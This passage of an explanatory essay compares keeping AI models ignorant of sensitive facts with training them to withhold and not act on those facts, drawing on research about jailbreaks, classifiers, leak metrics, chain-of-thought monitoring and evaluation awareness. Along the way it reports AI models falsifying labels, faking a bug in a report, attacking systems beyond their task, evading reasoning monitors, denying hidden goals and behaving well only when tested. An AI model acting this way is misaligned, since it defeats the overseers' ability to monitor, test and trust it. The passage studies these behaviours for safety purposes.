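| 45% | 33% | 4% | 36 |
| 90% | 20% | 20% | 72 |

When both groups face the same refusal rate, a refusal no longer changes the odds, but 72 of every 100 people lose help they could safely have had. The developer could also remove the leak by answering everyone, if the answer itself is safe.

In practice, a uniform rule would usually depend on the question. A chatbot might refuse all questions about doses of the medicine, or give everyone who asks the same leaflet, with a warning for people who have the condition. Anyone who has seen the question then learns nothing more about the user from the reply. This kind of restraint would work just as well in a model that had not inferred the condition. Such a rule does not work for advice that has to fit the person asking.

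### Training refusals

Developers usually teach a chatbot to withhold things by training it on examples of good refusals or by rewarding appropriate ones. The resulting behaviour can be shallow, meaning that it depends on a small part of the reply or the prompt. One hypothesis is that training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. If a reply begins by complying, the model tends to continue it like any other helpful answer.

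The formatting of the prompt also affects refusal. When Zhao and colleagues left out the formatting tokens that follow a harmful request, the refusal rate fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. The requests were just as harmful as before, so the refusals must have depended partly on tokens unrelated to harm.

Researchers have tried to make refusals deeper by training models to stop and refuse partway through a harmful reply. This training still requires examples of what to refuse. For many hidden facts, a developer cannot specify the right reply for every case but may know that a certain clue should not change the reply.

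### Consistency training

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond the same way with and without a clue that should be irrelevant. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's wrong opinion, and a jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. Each training pair has a clean prompt, such as a multiple-choice question, and a wrapped prompt that adds a clue, such as the user saying they like answer A.

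One version of the method works on outputs. The original model, with weights θ₀, writes a reply *y* to the clean prompt, and training makes this reply more likely after the wrapped prompt:

$$L_{\text{output}}=-\log P_\theta(y\mid x_{\text{wrapped}}),\qquad y\sim P_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}})$$

The other version works on activations. It moves the activations for the wrapped prompt towards those that the original model had for the clean one:

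$$L_{\text{activation}}=\mathbb E_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

The average covers every layer ℓ and every position *t* in the two prompts' shared ending. Training on all positions made the models behave erratically.

Both versions use training targets generated by the model itself, so nobody has to write ideal replies. Output training aims at restraint, because the model may represent the clue in any way as long as its reply stays the same. Activation training comes closer to aiming at ignorance, because it penalises any trace of the clue at the positions it covers.

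For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the model refused the clean request and complied with the wrapped one. The table gives percentages for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning switched off.

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Before | Activation training | Output training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with harmful requests (ClearHarm) | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |
| Complied with harmful requests (WildguardTest) | 47.2 | 24.0 | 8.4 |
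| Answered harmless requests that look harmful (XSTest) | 89.5 | 81.4 | 77.9 |
| Answered harmless requests that look harmful (WildJailbreak) | 98.1 | 95.2 | 73.1 |
| Did not pick the user's wrong answer | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 |

Output training nearly eliminated compliance on ClearHarm, but it also made the model refuse many harmless requests. The drop in compliance with harmless requests on WildJailbreak is much too large to be chance. The drop on XSTest is less certain, because that set has only 86 prompts. Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings by a score that combined safety and helpfulness, and some milder settings reduced helpfulness less. They expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would help.

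They then measured how each version changed the activations of Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, in the sycophancy experiment. As output training made the replies more alike, the activations for the clean and wrapped prompts moved further apart. We would expect this if the model still represented the user's opinion but acted on it less. However, the distance does not show what differs between the activations, so a probe for the user's opinion would be better evidence that the model still represents it.

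These clues are stated in the prompt, whereas the netball player's sex is not. A developer could apply the method to sex by pairing questions that mention netball with the same questions about a neutral sport. That would suit hiring, where sex should not affect the decision, but it would also remove any difference in iron advice. For evaluation awareness, the pairs could be tasks with and without signs of a test. Using the reply to the version without signs as the target would teach the model to behave in a test as it does when nothing suggests one. Developers need to see that behaviour, even if it is bad.

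Irpan and colleagues point out that the method assumes good behaviour on the clean prompt. If the model behaves badly there, it learns to behave badly everywhere. They also warn that a model might generalise too far and ignore information that matters.

### Counterfactual reflection training

Another method changes what the model represents while it works, without showing it any example of the desired behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues reasoned that if a model thinks with the same representations that it uses to speak, then teaching it what it would say about a situation should change how it acts there. They tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5:

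1. They had the model start 10,000 tasks and stopped each one at a random point.
2. They added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. They gave the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it write a reflection on the task.
4. They removed the principles and trained the model to write the same reflection when it saw only the unfinished task and the question.

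The later tests never included the question. In one, the model had to write a progress report after an agent had failed to find a software bug and faked one. In the other, the model played a professional role with a hidden instruction to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients pay more. Another model graded each reply from 0 (open honesty) to 1 (open deception).

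| Average score | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report on a faked bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instruction to deceive | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "truth" and "transparent" appeared more often in the Jacobian lens before the model replied. Removing the lens vectors for such words eliminated most of the improvement in the bug reports and part of the improvement in the role-plays.

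Nanda's earlier objection to removing lens vectors limits this evidence. Removing the vectors for words about honesty may make it harder for the model to write an admission, whatever it represents about the situation. The lower scores after training do not depend on those removals, so the evidence that training changed behaviour is stronger than the evidence for how it did so.

Unlike keeping the model ignorant, this training leaves the model's representation of the hidden instruction in place and adds others that count against following it. But on the role-plays, the model improved mainly by telling users about the instruction. A developer who wanted a model to keep users' pregnancies private would need to check that such training had not also made it more likely to disclose them.

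### What people can and cannot disregard

Joseph Raz described this kind of restraint in people in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), where he defined an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act for some other reason. One of his examples is a man who promises his wife that he will consider only their son's interests when choosing the boy's schooling. The cost of a school is still a reason against choosing it, and he may be aware of that, but his promise is a reason not to base his decision on cost.

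L. Jonathan Cohen's *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992) distinguishes believing a claim from accepting it. Belief is a disposition to feel that the claim is true, which a person can't directly choose to have. A person can, however, choose to accept a claim, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. For example, a defence lawyer can believe that a client is guilty and still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that the client is innocent. In these terms, ignorance as a safety goal concerns something like a model's beliefs, while restraint concerns what it accepts.

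Courts depend on this ability because a judge in a trial without a jury may have to rule that some evidence is inadmissible and then decide the case as if they had never heard it. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) tested 265 American judges with written cases. For each case, a control group made a decision without the inadmissible information, while other judges decided the same question with that information added.

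In one case, a teacher had lost his right arm after a truck hit him, and judges had to set damages for his pain and suffering. Some judges read that his lawyer had demanded a particular sum in pretrial settlement talks. The materials included a reminder that such talks are inadmissible.

| What the judges read | Average award | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| A demand for $175,000 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
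| No specific sum (control) | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| A demand for $10 million | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |
| No specific sum (control) | $808,000 | $700,000 |

There are two control groups because the wording of the cases differed slightly. The medians moved less than the averages, so the largest awards account for much of the gap. But the low demand also lowered the typical award and the high demand raised it, both by statistically significant amounts.

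The judges also failed to disregard a plaintiff's criminal record, a conversation between a lawyer and a client, the sexual history of an alleged rape victim, and information that the government had promised not to use at sentencing. They were better at disregarding the outcome of a police search when ruling on whether the police had good grounds for it. They could also disregard a confession the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer. According to a blog post about the study, *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations* (2011), 20.7% of the judges who knew of the confession convicted, compared with 17.7% of those who did not. Only about 100 judges saw this case, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

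Wistrich and colleagues conclude from earlier research, mostly on mock jurors, that people disregard information more successfully when they don't need it to reach a sound decision, when it is not vivid or emotional, and when they have a reason to doubt it. Trying to ignore information can backfire and give it more influence. Some mock jurors overcorrected and favoured the side the information would have hurt. Overcorrecting also violates the rule against acting on a fact, since the fact still changes the decision.

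Language models similarly have difficulty controlling what they represent, although not always what they write. When Gurnee and colleagues told a model not to think about a concept while copying a sentence, the concept usually appeared in the lens anyway, but the model copied every sentence perfectly. The concept was useless for that task, whereas the judges had to ignore information that bore on their decision. Ignoring relevant information is the harder problem, and the one that matters for hiring or medical advice.

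### Where the comparison with judges fails

The judges' results don't show that models will fail in the same way. A court can only instruct a judge, while a developer can also retrain a model or change its activations, as in the hiring experiments.

It is also unclear whether the judges could not disregard the information or chose not to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue in *Intentionally Biased* that people often deliberately use information they "should" ignore. A judge might privately think a plaintiff's record is relevant and the rule excluding it is a mistake. If so, the study of judges partly measures disagreement with the rules and is weaker evidence of how hard it is to set a known fact aside.

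In another respect, models have the harder task. A judge knows which evidence to disregard because a lawyer objected to it and someone ruled on the objection. A model may infer a user's sex from a mention of netball when nobody, including the developer, has identified that inference as one to set aside. Every copy of a model can also err in the same direction, whereas different judges' errors may partly cancel out. But having copies makes failures easier to study, because researchers can give the same model two versions of a case, as the next section describes.

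Cohen's idea of acceptance may not fit models at all. A lawyer who accepts a client's innocence has adopted a policy and can apply it to unforeseen questions. Consistency training rewards a model for giving matching replies to particular pairs of prompts. The model could learn to do this through a general policy of setting the clue aside or through many narrow habits, and only new kinds of cases would show which it had learned.

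### Separating the component that sees the fact

Wistrich and colleagues write that the best way to keep inadmissible information from influencing jurors is to shield them from it. In a jury trial, the judge hears the disputed evidence and rules on it, and the jury that decides the case may never learn that the evidence exists. Developers can divide an AI system in the same way. One component receives the sensitive material and passes a limited message to a second component, which chooses the action using only that message.

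Let *S* be the sensitive fact, *M* the message and *Y* the action. If the second component receives nothing else that depends on *S*, and the message can take at most *k* different values, the data processing inequality gives

$$I(S;Y)\;\le\;I(S;M)\;\le\;\log_2 k$$

The action can't reveal more about the fact than the message does. For example, a component with access to a patient's records could tell a medical chatbot only whether a medicine is safe for that patient. This message has two values, so it carries at most one bit. The chatbot can give useful advice without learning whether the problem is pregnancy, kidney disease or another medicine.

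Even a one-bit message can reveal too much. If pregnancy is the most common reason for a "no", the message is strong evidence of pregnancy, and the chatbot may infer it. In hiring, one component might read each application and score three skills from 1 to 5, and a second component might choose candidates from those scores alone. The three scores have 5³ = 125 possible combinations, or about seven bits, which is more than enough to encode an applicant's sex. If the first component gives women different scores for the same skills, their sex will affect the decision even though the second component never learns it.

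Separation therefore moves the problem to the message. This is an improvement if the message is short and has a fixed format, because people can then inspect it and compare it across groups. A free-text summary offers much less protection, since its wording can convey almost any information.

The design also requires a divisible task. A medical chatbot that gets its information from the user's own questions already has the word "netball" in its input. An agent that edits code has to read the files, which may contain signs that it is in a test. Removing those signs from the input of the component that acts would raise the same difficulties as any other attempt to keep a model ignorant.

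## How to check that a model holds back

Restraint concerns what a model does and says, so a developer can check much of it from the outputs. They can find a stated fact by searching individual replies, but they have to look at many replies together to find a leak. To find silent action, they have to compare a reply with the one the model would have given if the clue had been different.

### Screening for stated facts

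A second model can read the text of each conversation and block anything it recognises as forbidden. Anthropic built such a system to stop its chatbots from giving out information about weapons. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how it works:

1. Developers write rules in ordinary language about what the chatbot may and may not discuss. They call these rules a constitution, which is a different document from the one on how Claude should behave. The rules for chemical weapons permit high-school chemistry and forbid advice on acquiring restricted chemicals.
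2. A language model uses the rules to write thousands of permitted and forbidden requests and replies. The developers add translations and paraphrases for variety.
3. One classifier learns from these examples to screen requests, and another learns to screen replies.
4. After every token of a reply, the second classifier estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful. The system can therefore stop a reply partway through.

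In automated tests with new jailbreaks, the chatbot refused 14% of the attempts without the classifiers and over 95% with them. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased compute use by 23.7%.

Judging a reply by itself proved to be a weakness, because some harmful replies look innocent without the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore built a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). This took more compute, so in the final version a linear probe on the chatbot's activations checks every exchange first. It passes about 5.5% of them to the larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

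| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attacks | Real requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The savings in computing are large, but the evidence that the last system is harder to defeat is weaker than it appears from the table. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the oldest system's rate, they could have expected to find about four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

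These systems look for a subject that people can describe in advance and recognise in a text. A similar classifier for users' sex would probably miss replies that depend on the user's sex without mentioning it, such as the recommendation of 18 mg.

### Looking for leaks in a record

A reply that passes every filter can still move an observer's beliefs. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure a leak by the size of this movement. Let *q* be the question the observer wants to answer, *a** the right answer and *h* the record of exchanges they have seen. Then

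$$\text{leak}=p(a^*\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*\mid h,q)}{p(a^*\mid q)}$$

The logarithm compares the observer's belief in the right answer before and after reading the record. Multiplying by the final belief gives more weight to leaks that leave the observer nearly certain. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

Suppose one reply raises an observer's belief that the netball player is a woman from 50% to 60%. It leaks 0.16 bits. The ten replies in the earlier calculation, which raised the belief to 98%, together leak 0.95 bits. A reviewer who accepted every reply that leaked less than 0.2 bits would accept all ten.

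Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on how leaks add up. If a safeguard keeps the expected leak from each answer below ε, the expected leak from *k* answers is at most

$$k\varepsilon + D$$

where *D* accounts for dependence between the answers and is zero if they are independent given the truth. To keep the total below 0.1 bits over 100 independent answers, a developer would have to hold each one to 0.001 bits.

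One way to do this is to withhold answers at random. If an answer could leak up to 0.01 bits, the model could answer only one question in ten and would have to leave the rest blank. Ordinary users would lose nine tenths of the benefit, much as they did when a chatbot had to refuse everyone equally to hide a medical condition.

The researchers tested this kind of inference on biology and chemistry questions from WMDP. A small model tried to answer them with information from a larger one, while a filter checked each exchange. On average, the small model learned more from individually harmless answers than from trying to force the larger model to give a forbidden one. When it asked harmless questions, the small model typically used six exchanges per WMDP question, and the filter flagged at most about one exchange for every three WMDP questions.

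A developer can run a similar test for a fact about users. They collect the chatbot's replies to users whose sex is known, remove whatever the observer would not see, and train a classifier to guess each user's sex. They then compare the classifier's accuracy when it is given one, ten and a hundred replies. The data has to include refusals and actions, since these can also reveal the user's sex, and it has to link conversations that the same observer could read.

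This test requires the developer to keep long records labelled with the fact they want to protect, and those records could leak. If the classifier fails to guess the fact, that also doesn't show that others would fail, since an employer who knows the user may need less evidence.

### Changing only the clue

A developer can test for silent action by comparing a model's replies to two prompts that differ only in the clue. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated this test for decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026). A language model read some applications and suggested details that might affect a decision. It then wrote two versions of each application, one that emphasized a suggested detail and one that removed it or played it down.

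Only pairs with different decisions provide evidence of an effect. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the detail, and *c* the number in which it accepts only the other version. Models choose words partly at random, so some decisions would change even if the prompts were identical, but those changes should go both ways equally often. McNemar's test measures how uneven they are:

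$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

If 40 of 1,000 pairs change in one direction and 20 in the other, *z* = 2.6. This exceeds the usual cutoff of 1.96, so chance would rarely produce such an imbalance.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models, using 766 to 2,500 applications for each detail they varied. In one case, adding a sentence about belonging to a minority religion raised Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate by 3.7 percentage points. The model's reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the replies where the decision changed. For one applicant, it treated the same level of debt as insurmountable in one version of the application and acceptable in the other.

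If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, testing a hundred details that have no effect would produce about five false alarms. Arcuschin and colleagues prevent this by dividing the 5% by the number of details they test. They also use a model to reject pairs in which something besides the tested detail changed, though some unlikely combinations remain, such as a Hispanic-sounding name with a Hindu affiliation.

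The wording around the pair also affects the result. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) tested social bias with 54 versions of a prompt. Asking models to reason first significantly strengthened their preferences when they had to choose directly between two options. A developer who tests only one wording may therefore be measuring an effect of that wording.

Even a perfectly matched pair of prompts shows only that the clue affects the reply. Researchers still have to change the model's representation of an inference to find out whether the model acted on it.

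### How many trials a test needs

Small effects take a lot of data to detect. Suppose that a chatbot refuses 10% of questions from one group and 12% from another, and that the developer tests separate questions for each group. The number needed per group is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.10\times0.90+0.12\times0.88\big]}{(0.12-0.10)^2}\approx 3{,}800$$

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. Telling 10% from 11% would take about 14,700 answers per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

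Matched pairs can need far fewer. If the clue adds a refusal in 3% of pairs and removes one in 1%, about 780 pairs are enough to detect the same two-point difference. Most of the variation between questions cancels out because both versions contain the same question.

Some failures are so rare that a test may never produce one. If a model keeps a secret in all of 3,000 trials, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, because the upper bound when no trial fails is about 3 divided by the number of trials. At a rate of 0.1%, a million conversations would contain about 1,000 failures. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

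The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the developer notices every failure.

Rates this low occur in current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which Apollo Research had Astra, OpenAI's most capable widely released model, label data for simulated research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of 300 runs would have a 60% chance of finding no falsified labels. When the prompt explained the harm that false labels would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the rate for that prompt below about 0.015%.

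### Reading the chain of thought

A model's chain of thought can show why it gave an answer, even when the answer itself does not. For example, a model that scores badly on a test may lack the ability or may be sandbagging. Its answers look the same in both cases, but its chain of thought may include a decision to fail.

OpenAI compared monitors that see only a model's chain of thought, only its actions and final answers, or both. In tests where the model was under no pressure to hide anything, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally helped.

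Astra's reasoning was less informative than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, some of them nearly empty. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, but it persisted in a few tests. In one set of health questions, adding a clue shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them in a way that looked independent of the clue. Astra's final answers mentioned the clue more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that ignored the final answers would have missed useful evidence.

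Astra is also much better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their chains of thought, such as avoiding certain words. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly.

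OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that the company's concerns come largely from tests in which Astra was told to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that evasion works mainly on tasks the model can do without written reasoning. But Astra can do many more such tasks than earlier models. In sabotage tests, a sensitive monitor designed for the task caught nearly every attempt when it could see both reasoning and actions, while OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to give sabotage the most urgent rating.

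Future designs could leave even less readable reasoning to check. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through some of the same layers repeatedly. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts fear other companies will extend this technique until models reason without readable steps. OpenAI is confident that the new architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but the experts are mainly concerned about the precedent it sets.

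The chain of thought is most useful for checking restraint when it mentions the inference. For example, if it mentions the user's sex before recommending a dose, the developer can test whether that inference affected the recommendation. The developer still needs the paired prompts when the chain of thought doesn't mention the user's sex.

### When the model recognises the test

All of these checks assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers tests that cover a limited set of situations and models whose behaviour can depend on signs of a test. If two possible models behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere, the developer cannot use those tests to distinguish them, however often the tests are repeated.

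The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and it doesn't show that any real model behaves this way. Nobody can test everything, so some doubt would remain even if models never recognised tests. Recognition makes the doubt more serious because a model could then pass by following one simple rule, to behave well whenever something suggests a test.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid without stepping into lava. One version is always careful, while the other takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Every test layout has guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. The table shows how often each version failed in 100,000 runs per condition.

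| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always careful | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Careful only when it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

He also trained a small Llama model to write one label when its system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced ordinary use. The model chose the right label on every new question. When he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time and usually gave no valid label. Rewording a test may therefore expose a model that, like this one, relies on particular wording, but a model with a broader ability to recognise tests could pass the reworded version too.

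More realistic tests reduce the problem. Let *Z* be everything the model can observe and *R* whether it is in a test or in real use, with equal odds. If *V* is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any behaviour, then

$$V\le\sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)}$$

with information measured in natural units. If nothing distinguishes a test from real use, the behaviour has to be the same. But the bound loosens quickly. Only 0.02 units, or about 0.03 bits, leaves room for a difference of 20 percentage points.

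OpenAI tried to make a realistic test by replaying 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra continued each task from the original conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. OpenAI flagged 34 of Astra's continuations for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 of Sol's. A judge that compared Astra's simulated continuations with the original ones mistook the simulated one for the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

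That judge might miss signs that Astra detects. In a substantial share of Apollo's runs, Astra also mentioned being tested, and Apollo concluded that the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. Recognising a test can also make a model's results look worse. In simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked computer systems outside its assigned task, but it often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced the attacks.

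### Adding activation readings

Questioning a model that keeps a secret well may produce no evidence of the secret. In *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the Deception Team at FAR.AI (2026) trained a model to use the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and to deny having this goal. Another model questioned it and got only convincing denials. Reading many of its physics answers would still reveal the habit, but many secrets affect outputs much less often.

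The team argues that probes can help because they use the monitored model's own representations, so a probe doesn't have to be as capable as the model. A probe also has no goals that could lead it to cooperate with a misbehaving model. The team accepts that probes can lose information and fail on new kinds of text. Training might also teach a model to evade them, though the team expects this to be harder than evading a monitor that reads outputs, because changing internal representations tends to damage a model's abilities.

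Cunningham and colleagues have more direct evidence that probes and text classifiers complement each other. Rankings of jailbreak attempts differed more between their probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers, so the probe and the text classifiers tended to miss different attacks. A probe combined with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone.

A model can represent a fact and still hold it back, so finding the fact in its activations is not a failure. Developers can use the finding to choose which conversations to examine. Where the model seems to represent the user's sex, they can check whether it discloses that inference or acts on it without saying so. They can also separate test transcripts by whether the model seems to recognise a test. OpenAI did something similar using the models' stated awareness of being tested. When it excluded tasks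 where either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

An activation reader could extend this comparison to awareness the model doesn't state, but any cases it missed would remain in the other group. The two groups of transcripts may also differ in difficulty or subject. Comparing responses to the same prompts with and without the representation of awareness suppressed gives a cleaner comparison.

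The table compares monitoring for ignorance with monitoring for each form of restraint.

| Goal | What to observe | Access needed | When to check | Typical miss | What a clean result supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Activations, and answers after retraining | Weights, activations and labelled examples | Before release, after every update and, for facts inferred from prompts, during use | A fact in a form the reader can't decode, or one that is inactive during the test | These methods did not find the fact in these contexts |
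| Restraint: not stating | Each reply, with its prompt | The text of conversations | As the model writes | A hint, or a reply that depends on the fact without mentioning it | The model rarely states the fact in a form the classifier recognises |
| Restraint: not disclosing | Many replies, refusals and actions together | Linked records labelled with the fact | Repeatedly, as records grow | An observer with more background knowledge or a longer record | This observer learns little from a record of this length |
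| Restraint: not acting | Replies to prompts that differ only in the clue | The ability to send many prompts, plus activations to test what caused a difference | Before release and after every update | A small or rare effect, or one that disappears when the model recognises a test | Any effect of the clue is probably below a stated size on prompts like these |

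## The case for restraint over ignorance, premise by premise

The case for choosing restraint over ignorance rests on four premises:

1. A model that predicts text well has to make many inferences that its developers don't want.
2. Attempts to prevent those inferences either fail or cost too much useful ability.
3. An inference does harm only through what the model then says or does.
4. Developers can limit what a model says and does, and check those limits, well enough.

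If all four premises are true, restraint is the more realistic goal. But if premises 1 and 2 are true and premise 4 is false, developers could achieve neither goal and would have to keep the model away from tasks where the fact matters.

A fair comparison also applies the same standard to both goals. It would be inconsistent to reject a filter because it misses 2% of the relevant documents and then accept a refusal that an attacker can remove with a few hundred training steps.

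### Facts that ordinary text keeps implying

Premise 1 is too strong. Training on prediction rewards an inference only if the inferred fact affects the words that follow, and models often fail to guess facts about users from a single conversation. The argument needs only the weaker claim that a good predictor can make many unwanted inferences and that its developers can't choose which ones it will make. A developer who wants the model to be ignorant has to prevent the inference in every conversation, so occasional failures to infer don't help much.

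Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports premise 2 with the example of an AI system whose developers don't want it to notice that the Earth is round. While the system is weak, they can feed it arguments for a flat Earth. As it learns more, it comes across the lengths of shadows in Alexandria and Syene, two ancient Egyptian cities. It then uses trigonometry to work out the Earth's shape and circumference.

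The developers can't remove trigonometry without ruining the system for other work. They also can't catch the belief at an early stage, because the system can form it all at once by combining geometry, a map and an understanding of shadows, none of which is about the shape of the Earth.

The example works because evidence for a round Earth is everywhere. Suppose that *n* documents each contain enough to give a fact away, and that a filter catches 98% of such documents, independently of one another. The chance that at least one gets through is

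$$1-0.98^{\,n}$$

The chance that at least one document gets past the filter is 18% for ten documents. For 1,000 documents it is almost 100%, and about 20 of them will get through. A model usually has to be trained on a fact more than once to learn it, so filtering is easier than this calculation suggests, but rare facts are still easier to filter out than common ones.

How much removing a fact harms a model depends on what else the model learns from the same text. O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological weapons without harming unrelated abilities. But to stop a model from inferring users' sex, a developer would have to remove much of what people write about their work, health, families and hobbies.

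Better reasoning could weaken this distinction by letting a model work out specialised facts from ordinary ones, as the system in Soares's example does. This is possible only if the remaining text contains enough information to determine those facts. Much specialised biology consists of experimental results that general theory did not determine, and a model without the results would have to guess or run the experiments. But a stronger model could narrow down the possibilities, so filtering that hides a fact from today's models may not hide it from later ones.

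Another objection is that premise 2 treats prevention as all or nothing. In the hiring experiments, even imperfect erasure of race and sex reduced bias. A defender of restraint can accept this result. The bias fell because the models acted less on race and sex, so methods designed for ignorance can be good ways to achieve restraint.

Premises 1 and 2 therefore hold for most facts about a user or a situation. They are much weaker for knowledge that appears only in a small body of text and can't be inferred from the rest.

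### Whether an inference can itself wrong someone

Suppose a model represents a user's illness, but nothing it ever writes depends on that representation. By premise 3, the representation has not harmed the user. Some philosophers would dispute this if a person had made the inference.

In an example from Basu and Schroeder (2018), in *Doxastic Wronging*, a recovering alcoholic drinks nothing at a party, but a colleague spills wine on their sleeve. At home, their partner smells the alcohol and believes they are drinking again. The recovering alcoholic may feel that the partner owes them an apology for the belief, even if the partner never mentions it. Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, gives three marks of such a wrong:

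- It is a wrong to somebody in particular.
- The belief commits the wrong, whatever consequences follow from acting on it.
- It is wrong because of what the belief says about the person.

Her explanation is that people depend on one another for self-respect, so it matters to them how others think of them. Believing something also commits the believer to its truth, unlike doubting or fearing it.

The belief may even fit the evidence. Basu discusses the Black historian John Hope Franklin, whom a woman mistook for staff at a club where he was a member. Almost all of the staff and almost none of the members were Black, so the statistics supported her guess. Basu (2018) argues in *The wrongs of racist beliefs* that an unjust world can make many objectionable beliefs look rational. A language model that mistakes a woman for a man because she asks about technical subjects relies on the same kind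 of statistical evidence.

Basu also considers whether a true belief can wrong someone by violating their privacy. A burglar who reads someone's love letters violates their privacy by learning what is in them, and a person who merely looks up details that someone else has leaked may do so too. She is not confident that a true belief can wrong someone this way, but if it can, a model's accurate guess about someone's illness is a plausible example.

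*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) extends the idea to AI. Its main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. It scored Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, at 8, and Vernon Prater, a white man with convictions for armed robbery, at 3. The two authors disagree about premise 3. One finds it intuitive that the score itself wronged Borden, while the other does not if nobody ever acts on the score or discloses it.

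In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre find some intuitive force in the examples but think the wrong lies in something closely related to the belief. The partner may have owed the recovering alcoholic a chance to explain, or more effort to find out what happened. On this view, a belief can be morally wrong only because something else was morally wrong.

Enoch and Spectre first ask what happens if the partner only raises their estimate from 0.1 to 0.8, without forming a belief. The complaint seems to be the same. But the smell of wine is evidence, and refusing to revise an estimate in response to evidence is irrational. If estimates can wrong people too, morality will constantly conflict with good reasoning. Defenders of the idea that beliefs can wrong people reply that beliefs differ from estimates because forming a belief closes an inquiry and some beliefs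 amount to blame.

Enoch and Spectre also doubt that anyone could knowingly follow a moral duty to disbelieve the evidence. Such a person would have to think something like "my evidence shows that my friend behaved shamefully, but I believe that my friend didn't", which is close to a contradiction. They allow that a person might manage it by not reflecting on it, but they count that against the theory.

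This dispute matters for language models because a model that predicts text has something like an estimate, such as a probability of 0.8 that the user is a woman. If only settled beliefs can wrong people, the objection does not apply to much of what a model infers. If estimates can too, any model that learns from text about people will wrong them constantly, and premises 1 and 2 suggest that its developers can do little about it.

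A restrained representation may not be a belief. Ma and Valton treat a belief mainly as a disposition to reason and act as if something were true. A model that meets the strict standard for not acting on a fact has no disposition to act as if that fact were true, although it might still use the fact in its internal computation.

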